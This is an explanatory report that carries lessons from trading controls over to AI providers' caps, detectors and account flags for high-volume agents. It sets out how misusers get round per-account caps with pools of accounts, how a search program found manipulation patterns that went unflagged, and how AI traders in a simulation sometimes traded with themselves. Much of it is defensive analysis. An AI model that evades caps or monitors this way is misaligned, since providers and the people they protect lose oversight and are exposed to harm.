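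Oslo's stock exchange introduced a charge the same year, but only on orders beyond 70 per trade. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that traders sent fewer orders per trade, while spreads, the number of shares on offer and volatility hardly changed.

The different designs probably explain much of the difference. Suppose a market maker sends *q* orders for each trade and pays a fee of *f* for every order beyond a free allowance of *A*. Then:

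added cost per trade = f × (q − A), or zero if q is below A

A market maker that sends 50 orders per trade pays 50 fees if there is no allowance, and has to recover them by offering other investors worse prices. With an allowance of 70 orders per trade, it pays nothing and has no reason to change its prices. The Oslo charge also exempted many orders that stayed in the book for more than a second, so it fell mainly on very brief ones.

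India's rules exempt orders priced close to the last trade, which similarly protects most market making. Nidhi Aggarwal, Venkatesh Panchapagesan and Susan Thomas studied two versions of the charge on India's National Stock Exchange and found that its effect depended on its design. Before-and-after comparisons like these can't fully separate a charge's effect from that of other changes in the same months, so the contrast between Canada and Oslo is only suggestive.

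It makes sense for an AI provider to apply a charge or cap only above the normal range for honest agents of the same kind. A limit on every request would fall mostly on honest customers, because they send most of the requests.

### What a cap costs an evader

The usual way round a cap is to spread the traffic over a pool of accounts, as the distillation campaigns did. The extra cost is easy to work out. To send *R* requests a day under a cap of *r* requests per account, an operator needs *R* ÷ *r* accounts. If each account lasts *L* days before the provider closes it, the operator has to replace *R* ÷ (*r* × *L*) of them a day. If each costs *c*, then:

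daily cost = (R × c) ÷ (r × L)

The following figures are illustrative and assume that the operator wants to send a million requests a day and that replacing an account costs $20.

| Cap per account per day | Account life | Accounts in use | Replaced each day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 10 days | 1,000 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 500 requests | 10 days | 2,000 | 200 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 requests | 5 days | 1,000 | 200 | $4,000 |
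| 500 requests | 5 days | 2,000 | 400 | $8,000 |

Halving the life of a fraudulent account raises the operator's cost exactly as much as halving the cap, but it need not affect honest customers. A customer whose agent sends 800 requests a day would lose 300 of them under the lower cap. That customer would notice nothing if the provider closed fraudulent accounts in five days instead of ten, as long as it did so through better detection and not by closing more accounts on weak evidence.

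A lower cap may not even raise the cost, because it has no effect on an operator who already stays below it, such as Moonshot, whose accounts averaged six requests a day. For such an operator, the formula should use the rate the operator has chosen.

The cap can also drop out of the formula entirely. Suppose the provider closes an account once it has seen *K* suspicious requests from it, however long they take to arrive. The account then lasts *K* ÷ *r* days, and:

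daily cost = (R × c) ÷ K

If *K* is 10,000, an account that sends 1,000 requests a day lasts ten days, and one that sends 500 lasts twenty. The operator's cost is $2,000 a day in both cases, because the lower rate requires twice as many accounts but the operator replaces each half as often. A detector that needed only 5,000 requests would double the cost.

The price of an account is harder to estimate than these formulas suggest. OpenAI's customers reach its highest standard tier after buying $500 of credit, but an operator who uses the credit for its own requests loses only the unspent part when the account closes. Most of *c* is probably the cost of a new identity, a payment method, a network address and someone's time. Stricter identity checks would raise *c* but would also cause some trouble for every new customer.

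If each $20 account lasts ten days and is capped at 1,000 requests a day, the formula gives a cost of about $4 a day for a fraudster who needs 2,000 requests a day. An attacker who needs 7,200 requests on a single day has to buy eight accounts in advance, for $160. Neither cost is much of a deterrent. The cost becomes substantial only for work that needs enormous volume, such as illicit distillation, and the companies accused of that can probably afford several thousand dollars a day.

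### Checks before an order reaches the market

Finance also has controls based on what an order would do, not just on how many orders there are. The best-known argument for them is the case of Knight Capital, a US market maker. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and came close to bankruptcy. Knight's software had malfunctioned, and its own orders caused the loss, though it was not trying to deceive anyone.

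A pre-trade check examines each order before it reaches the exchange and rejects it if, for example, it is far too large or would take the trader's position over a limit. Markets Media's *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* says the controls US brokers must apply under SEC Rule 15c3-5 are mainly meant to stop runaway algorithms. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, examined pre-trade controls in 2024 in response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, and included guidance on them in a 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading.

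Guidance from FIA (2024), a trade association for the futures industry, lists message throttles alongside several related controls. Limits on repeated automated executions stop a program that keeps making the same trade, and a person must then restart it. Another control prevents a firm from trading with itself. A kill switch blocks all new orders from a trader or program and usually cancels the ones already waiting.

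### TradeGauntlet: testing caps on AI agents

Brokers have recently started to let customers' AI agents place orders, which makes it possible to test trading controls and AI agents together. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) does this in a simulated stock market built for the purpose. It reports 1,680 sessions in which the trader was an Anthropic model, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session represented 12 minutes of trading. Once a minute, the model saw the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, then decided what to do next.

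The models were given legitimate tasks. In some sessions they had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) as cheaply as possible, and in others they had to act as a market maker without holding more than 30 lots. Half of the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

The researchers compared two kinds of pre-trade check, which they call gates. The per-order gate rejected any order larger than twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price. It also stopped the model from placing orders at more than two prices on one side of the market and from trading with itself. The aggregate gate kept these rules and added a cap on the model's total waiting orders on each side.

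The cap stops traders from getting around the per-order gate by splitting a large order. If ten lots are normally on offer, the gate rejects an order for 60 lots but would accept six orders for ten at the same price. A cap of 20 lots on the total blocks the third order and any after it.

Neither model set off an alert while buying. As market makers, they set off alerts only by trading with themselves. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in ten of 30 sessions when it had no reminder and in two of 30 when it had one, while Haiku did it in three of 240. Both gates reduced the number to zero by rejecting any order that would trade against one of the model's own, so this result is not evidence about the models' judgement.

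The aggregate-gate condition reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (the lesser of the amounts it bought and sold, a rough measure of its market making) by about 15%. The cap on the total caused very little of this drop. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on the number of prices, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and nine exceeded the cap. A team that looked only at the 15% might remove the cap and keep the rule on the number of prices, which caused most of the drop.

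The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku, which had already rarely caused alerts, traded about a fifth less with the reminder and had no detectable reduction in alerts.

Nandi and colleagues also prove that a gate can make a detector's results meaningless. If the cap stops an account from showing more than twice the normal quantity, a detector set to alert at three times the normal quantity will never do so, however the trader behaves. AI providers could easily make the same mistake. A provider that caps accounts at 1,000 requests a day and looks for misuse in accounts that send more than 1,500 will find none.

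### What happened when a program searched for weaknesses

Honest agents may never find the gaps in a set of rules, so the researchers also wrote a program to search for order patterns that benefited from moving the price without setting off an alert. They tested each pattern it found on 100 simulated markets not used in the search.

The program found a manipulative pattern that set off no alerts in one version of the market, where prices were more likely to move the more one-sided the waiting orders were. The pattern gained 9.78 units, about 81% of the 12.06 gained by a simple manipulative pattern that set off alerts in all 100 tests. These gains measure only the benefit from moving the price. Both patterns lost money overall because of the cost of the spread.

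The best pattern the search found gained 6.14 with a cap of twice the normal quantity and 3.32 with a cap equal to the normal quantity. The caps' benefit was much less clear when the researchers fitted the market's reactions to real share prices. In the first search, the looser cap then made almost no difference, while the stricter cap roughly halved the gain. Longer searches suggested that the looser cap might remove around 40% of the gain. The stricter cap also shut two large honest market makers out of the market almost completely.

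The researchers then tried other detectors on the 2,400 test sessions with evasive patterns. One counted orders and cancellations per trade, and another learned from examples, using seven measures of how an account traded.

| Detector | Evasive sessions flagged | Large honest market maker flagged | Other honest traders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conduct rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
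| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned detector caught every evasive session but also flagged 15% of the large market maker's sessions. Its false-positive rate was 3% over all 500 honest sessions. If one session in a thousand were evasive, about 3% of its alerts would be correct. In a real market, the false-positive rate would depend heavily on how many of the honest traders were large market makers.

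Its perfect recall is also less impressive because the researchers trained and tested it on the same family of patterns. It relied most on a habit that all of the evasive patterns shared and the honest traders lacked, so a manipulator without that habit might escape it.

The throttle, which refused new orders once an account had cancelled more than 90% of its recent ones, hurt the same large market maker. It traded 9% less with both the throttle and the looser cap in place, but with the cap alone it traded slightly more than with no controls. As with Canada's message charge, a limit based on the number of messages hurt an honest trader who needed to send many of them.

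A simulation can't show how common misconduct is, how accurate a detector would be in a real market or whether any particular trading is legal. The same team wrote the honest traders, the manipulative patterns and the rules meant to tell them apart. The price reactions came from five US shares on one day in 2012. In a richer simulated market, a very large display of orders moved prices no more than a small one, which suggests the main experiment may overstate how much a cap protects. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds when the researchers asked it to look for evasive patterns itself, but this test used only one model and one prompt.

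For AI providers, the most important omission is that the simulation tested only one account. A cap on an account's total stops someone from evading a per-order cap by splitting one large order into six, but they can still spread the six orders across six accounts. A provider can close that gap only by linking the accounts and capping their combined total.

### Carrying trading safeguards over to agents

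Phil Venables, a security executive formerly at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, argued in May 2026 for applying the safeguards of automated trading to AI agents. This is a good idea for agents that do harm by accident. A company whose agent malfunctions is in much the same position as Knight Capital was. It doesn't want to hide what the agent is doing, it can install controls in its own systems, and it benefits if they work. A check on which systems an agent may enter could stop the agent that uses a password it found in a stray file, whatever its reasons.

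The speed of agents also favours automatic controls. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that a person could not realistically be expected to review each action at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. She said regulators were considering kill switches, among other measures. Her objection applies less to many other agents. The GTG-1002 case showed that a person can review hours of an agent's work in a few minutes, so a company could usually check the few most important steps.

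The comparison is weaker for setting limits. A broker can add up a trader's orders in dollars and reject the one that goes over the limit, but an agent's actions have no common unit. A limit on the number of actions would stop an agent from reading 10,000 files, which may be harmless, but allow it to delete one database, which could ruin a company. Controls on agents therefore have to depend on the kind of action, for example letting an agent read freely but requiring approval before it deletes anything.

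These controls also have to be in the right place. A broker's check works because every order has to pass through it on the way to the exchange. An AI provider isn't in that position, because the customer's software carries out the model's instructions. For example, cutting off the model won't stop a script that is already running. If the script is using a database, the database's owner can stop it by cancelling the agent's login, which is closer to an exchange's kill switch.

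None of this helps much against criminals who run their own agents. They will not install a check that stops their attack, and if a provider switches off one account, they can move to another. A broker faces a similar problem with a dishonest client, but it usually knows who the client is and can refuse to deal with them again.

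## What detection and limits cost legitimate high-volume users

Honest customers who run many agents are the most likely to suffer from a provider's mistakes, because their ordinary work closely resembles an attack. They send requests at night, run agents in parallel and leave them unattended for long stretches. Some also write about passwords and security flaws all day.

### Normal traffic from lawful agents

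Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

Unattended runs of one to six hours, like those in the GTG-1002 attacks, were therefore rare among Claude Code users at that time. But if customers started ten million turns a day (an illustrative figure), 10,000 of those turns would last longer than 45 minutes, and nearly all would be legitimate. Agents have become more capable since January, so the longest turns are probably longer now.

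A lack of human approval is a poor warning sign of misuse, because a detector that looked for it would flag many of the most experienced customers. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were probably still paying attention.

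Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from its public API for risk and autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Calls that hid code for stealing API keys inside ordinary-looking software also scored 8.0 for autonomy, but 6.0 for risk. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from tests of AI models rather than real attacks. It could only rate calls one at a time because it can't reliably group API requests into sessions.

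Regular night-time requests may come from a product feature. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists background sessions, scheduled tasks and teams of agents among the features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People also use these tools for much of the working week, and Anthropic puts the average for Claude Code users at 20 hours.

The best-documented example of very heavy lawful use is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude converted 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026 while Sumner monitored the work and corrected the instructions. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was working for the company whose model he used and was in little danger of a wrongful ban. An outside customer doing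 the same work might have been at greater risk.

At its busiest, the project had about 64 copies of Claude working at once. If each had sent a request every 15 seconds, they would have sent about four a second, close to GTG-1002's peak. The agents also worked through the night, saving 798 sets of changes to the code between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. on 6 May. They saved 695 in a single hour later that morning, but only 19 in the hour beginning at noon. Sumner blames such gaps on a slow disk, which could freeze the agents' work for minutes. An irregular tempo can therefore come from a hardware problem as well as from a person.

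The project used 77.9 billion input tokens, most of them cached, and 690 million output tokens, a ratio of about 113 to 1. Anthropic had treated a high ratio of input to output as a sign that GTG-1002 was analysing stolen data.

Averaged over 11 days, the traffic would have fitted within the per-minute token limits that Anthropic now sets for new customers, because cached text doesn't count towards them. But the work would have cost about $165,000 at API prices, or $15,000 a day, so a new customer with a $500 monthly spending cap would have had to stop after about 48 minutes.

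Even the content of Bun's requests can look suspicious. The team now fuzzes Bun's code day and night, using a program that feeds it malformed input to find crashes. The program sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which reproduces and fixes them. Attackers also search for such crashes, and may ask a model for much the same help reproducing them.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the misusers, along with 1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, or 9,999:

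precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the flagged accounts are innocent. Better recall would barely help, since catching all 100 misusers would raise the precision only to 0.99%. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| False-positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

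The false-positive rate has to be about 0.01%, or one innocent account in 10,000, for a flagged account to be as likely guilty as innocent. At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers who spent ten minutes on each flagged account would need about 1,680 hours, or 210 eight-hour days.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it catches 90% of the flagged misusers and clears 99% of the flagged innocent accounts, about 86 misusers and 100 innocent customers remain flagged, for a precision of 46%. But the innocent accounts that the detector flags are probably the ones that look most like attackers, so the second check may clear fewer of them. If it clears only 80%, 2,000 remain flagged and the precision is about 4%.

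An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 10,000 of the innocent accounts run agents at high volume, and the detector flags half of them but only about 0.5% of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but a high-volume user is about 100 times as likely to be flagged as any other user. In the TradeGauntlet simulation, a detector similarly flagged the large market maker in 15% of sessions and the other honest traders in none.

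The risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with time. If a detector checks every account once a month with a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent, about 11% of innocent customers are wrongly flagged at least once in a year.

### Developers mistaken for hackers

The best-documented mistakes involve Codex. OpenAI considered GPT-5.3-Codex unusually capable of cyberattacks when it released the model on 5 February 2026, and at first it limited access for all users, including legitimate ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was holding back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

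People who used the model through Codex faced a different safeguard. Automated classifiers scanned for signs of cyberattacks and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older, less capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the classifiers might affect legitimate developers while the company calibrated them.

At first, Codex didn't tell people when it rerouted their requests to another model. In the online discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber says Codex suddenly became slower and "got very different feeling" one afternoon. The subscriber switched on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. It happened again after they verified their identity with OpenAI. A bug had apparently caused some of the wrongful flags that week, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it quickly. In the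 forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes a promise from OpenAI to add notifications about rerouting.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from developers whom OpenAI's classifier had flagged for work such as reorganising a user interface or speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account, including those unrelated to security. An OpenAI employee thanked one developer and said the report would help tune the classifier.

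The next incident involved Guardian, a model that reviews an agent's actions in Codex. According to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), OpenAI changed Guardian's instructions on 9 July, and the model began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later and described the problem in its release notes as "a prompting regression".

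Vaughan argues that nobody can test such instructions well enough to guarantee that a change is an improvement. That may be true in general, but developers upload code constantly, so replaying a sample of everyday commands before the release would probably have caught this mistake.

The classifier may flag legitimate work partly because it misses context. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes user reports that words like "token", "scan" and "fuzz" triggered the classifier whatever their purpose, and that the resulting flag carried over to unrelated sessions. These users are guessing from outside, since OpenAI hasn't published how the classifier works. If a flag does stay with an account, it would hurt heavy users most, because they send more requests that could trigger it and have more work it could disrupt.

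These reports can't show how common wrongful flags are. Vaughan counted at least ten substantial complaints between April and July, which is very few for such a popular product, and some of the people who complained may not have been as innocent as they said. The count may also miss cases, because a developer whose requests go to a weaker model without notice may never find out. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API, says the company expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure.

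### When one user's behaviour affects everyone

A flag can also hurt people who have never dealt with OpenAI directly. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, and one of its 5,000 users does something that looks like hacking. If the company attaches a different identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can suspend only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the company's access to the model, which would leave all 5,000 users without the assistant.

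OpenAI encourages developers to send these identifiers for this reason. That seems fair where the developer can easily send them, but the 4,999 other users had no say in the decision and probably don't know the identifiers exist.

### Limits that heavy users reach

Usage limits probably affect more people than wrongful flags do, though usually less severely. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. On a service with a million subscribers, that could mean almost 50,000 people, about five times as many as a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag. Most of the people limited would probably have broken no rule.

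Codex users have made similar complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum about the retirement of two older models, a customer on a business plan said that a newer model used up the allowance before a full day's work was done. Another user said that changing a logo in 16 files, which took 36 lines of code, had used 11% of a five-hour limit. These are individual complaints, and usage can depend more on how much text the model reads than on how many lines it changes.

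In *Three possible bugs*, another user suspected that when OpenAI reset everyone's limits, accounts that were running a task didn't get the reset. If so, customers whose agents never stop would miss resets most often.

Customers can at least plan around a published limit by buying more capacity or moving some work to a cheaper model, but they can't plan for a false alarm that stops their agents halfway through a job.

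### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider that finds a suspicious account doesn't have to choose between ignoring it and banning it:

| Response | What an innocent customer loses | What a misuser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Some privacy | Continue as before |
| Ask for identity | Time and personal information | Continue until the deadline, or use a false identity |
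| Slow requests | Time on every job | Continue more slowly |
| Reroute to a weaker model | Quality, perhaps without noticing | Anything the weaker model can do |
| Block risky requests | Some steps, and possibly the whole job | Steps that look harmless |
| Ban the account | All work on the account | Open another account |

How far the provider should go depends on how sure it is, how much harm a response would prevent and how much it would hurt an innocent customer. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a misuser, *H* the harm that the response prevents if it does, and *C* the cost to the customer if it doesn't. The response does more good than harm on average if:

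H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

With the detector in the first example, *p* is 0.94%, so the harm prevented would have to be at least 105 times the harm caused by a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the two would only need to be about equal.

A ban that stops a serious break-in can exceed the ratio of 105, because such a break-in can cost millions of dollars. If a ban prevented a $2 million loss and cost an innocent customer $10,000, the ratio would be 200. But most misusers cause far smaller losses, and a banned attacker who returns within hours may cause almost as much damage as before. The provider should also compare the ban with the next mildest response. If blocking a few risky requests would prevent $1.9 million of the loss, the ban adds only $100,000 of protection. The ratio for choosing the ban over the block is then only about ten, unless the block itself would cost an innocent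 customer a lot.

Waiting can also allow serious harm. The attacker who took over a company's cloud systems in three hours would have finished long before a one-week deadline for identity documents. The attacker who misused an API key for three weeks, however, left the provider enough time to ask the key's owner about the traffic.

Blocking the most dangerous steps immediately and deciding about the account more slowly would suit both cases. It might also affect relatively few requests, since only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample of API traffic appeared to be irreversible. But stealing data is also irreversible, and an agent can do it by reading files, which looks harmless.

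Rerouting requests to a weaker model keeps a customer's work going. But if the provider does it silently, it can damage the work in ways that are hard to find later, which makes rerouting harder to justify. At its peak, Sumner's project produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. If a provider had silently rerouted it for an hour at that rate, a weaker model would have written up to 78,000 lines before anyone noticed. An error message would have stopped the work, but Sumner would have known where to resume.

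For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an extra automated check on suspicious requests and tells the customer that the reply may take longer. The customer can wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. If an account shows a lot of potentially risky activity, OpenAI may check every request from it for a time. This harms an innocent customer much less than hidden rerouting, but it will still slow down an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

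API suspension is harsher, apparently lasting seven days unless the customer gets access back sooner through support. A project like Sumner's would lose seven of its 11 days. A small firm that had promised its own customers a working service might not recover as easily as a large one.

### Verified access and market makers

A provider can reduce these mistakes by finding out in advance who does legitimate security work. OpenAI launched a programme for this in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers a particular person, service or project, but specialist models require separate approval for Red. OpenAI says most defenders need only the more basic access, while authorised testers who carry out attacks need stronger verification.

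Approval comes with conditions. From June, OpenAI required individual members who use its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, the theft of logins through fake messages or websites. OpenAI's safeguards still block members from stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. Customers must also switch on access for the right workspace, project or request, and OpenAI warns that the usual refusals apply until they do. *GPT-6 Cyber*, a specialist model that OpenAI released in November, is available through the same programme.

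Exchanges have been giving special terms to market makers for longer. A firm that registers as one typically agrees to offer both to buy and to sell for much of the trading day. In return, the exchange may charge it less or let it send more messages. Unlike Canada's message charge, this arrangement allows for the many orders a market maker has to cancel.

The exchange can check in its own records whether a market maker is keeping its side of the agreement, including how long the firm's offers were available and how large they were. It can still investigate the firm for spoofing. OpenAI can check who a security tester is, but it can't reliably tell from its logs whether the target's owner agreed to the test. It tells developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope themselves.

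A provider could get closer to the exchanges' arrangement by asking testers to register the systems they are allowed to test, then looking for requests aimed at anything else. This would catch a dishonest tester who went beyond the list, and an honest tester's agent that did so by accident. But it would also give the provider a list of the tester's clients, many of whom expect secrecy, and someone would have to confirm that the clients had agreed to the tests.

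A user with a good professional record may still be misusing the service. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws through official reward schemes, while also breaking into and extorting those companies. A verification process based on past rewards might have approved this person.

Verified routes can attract impostors too. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its schemes for education, security research and startups, and it now checks applicants to all three more strictly. Genuine students and founders therefore have to provide more evidence.

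Some honest customers still have no suitable route:

- Freelancers and students may have no employer to confirm what they do.
- Developers can't always pass the access on. In managed workspaces, OpenAI limits it to approved internal users, which leaves out a security firm's own customers.
- People who don't work in security have little reason to apply. The developer who was speeding up a machine-learning model could hardly have expected to need approval as a security professional.
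- Some applicants couldn't complete the process. Vaughan cites users who waited weeks for a decision, and others who said that the flags on their accounts had blocked the verification meant to clear them.

Daybreak also covers only one reason for a wrongful flag. A company that runs thousands of accounting agents overnight needs the provider to know that its volume is normal, not that its staff are security experts. Registration for high-volume customers would be closer to the exchanges' approach. Customers would describe their agents, expected hours and usual volume, and the provider would compare their traffic with that description. A criminal could register too, so registration should reduce false alarms about volume but not exempt anyone from checks on what their agents do.

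### What monitoring reveals about innocent people

Checking a suspicious account usually means reading some of its conversations. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would open the accounts of about 105 innocent customers for every misuser they found. If they also looked at five linked accounts for each innocent one, they would examine almost 60,000 accounts in total. Those accounts could contain unpublished code, medical questions or a company's plans for redundancies.

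Linking accounts can expose people even when nobody reads their conversations. A shared payment card or network address may show that two people live together, or that an employee uses a personal account at work. Details like those that led Anthropic to individual researchers in its distillation cases could also identify customers who have a good reason to use a false name, such as journalists or dissidents.

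An AI provider could limit this exposure by replacing names with codes, as the US audit trail does, searching for links between the coded accounts, and revealing identities only after the evidence had reached a set standard. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool for its study of agents, and its researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations. That approach works for statistics, but an investigator deciding whether to ban somebody will usually have to see what that person did.

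Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests. As an extra safeguard, OpenAI may block individual requests from these customers that look suspicious, sometimes partway through a reply. It doesn't explain why, but a provider that doesn't store conversations can't review them later, so it has to rely more on judging requests in real time. Customers with the most sensitive work may therefore face more interruptions in exchange for their privacy.

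### Notice and appeal

A customer who receives a warning needs to know what caused it. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains of a warning that didn't identify the request that triggered it, the rule involved or what to avoid in future. The developer was building ordinary business software, which almost always includes features such as logins, backups and data exports, and no longer knew how to use Codex safely.

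Detailed notices also help misusers, which is the main argument against them. If a provider names the phrase that set off its detector, an attacker can change the phrase and try again. But vague notices don't stop attackers from learning what sets off the detector, because they can experiment with disposable accounts. Vague notices mainly leave honest customers guessing, and some of those customers have begun to share advice on wording requests, which attackers can read too.

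A reasonable compromise is for the provider's notice to identify the request and the general rule, but not the score or threshold. The provider could delay the notice if it would tip off someone in the middle of an attack. OpenAI already tells users that its notice of an additional check doesn't mean it has found a violation.

An appeal also has to be answered quickly enough to help. OpenAI's customers can contact support about a suspension or a repeated block, but the company doesn't promise an answer within a set time. An answer that takes eight days comes too late to shorten a seven-day suspension. Using the feedback button doesn't immediately remove the extra checks. A provider could answer appeals from established customers with stalled work first, but new customers would then wait longer.

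Appeals can also give the provider a minimum estimate of how often it wrongly flags accounts. If it flags 10,000 accounts and correctly upholds 3,000 appeals, its precision is at most 70%. The true figure may be much lower, because many innocent customers will give up or move to a competitor without appealing. To estimate it properly, the provider would have to review a random sample of all flagged accounts, including those that never appealed.
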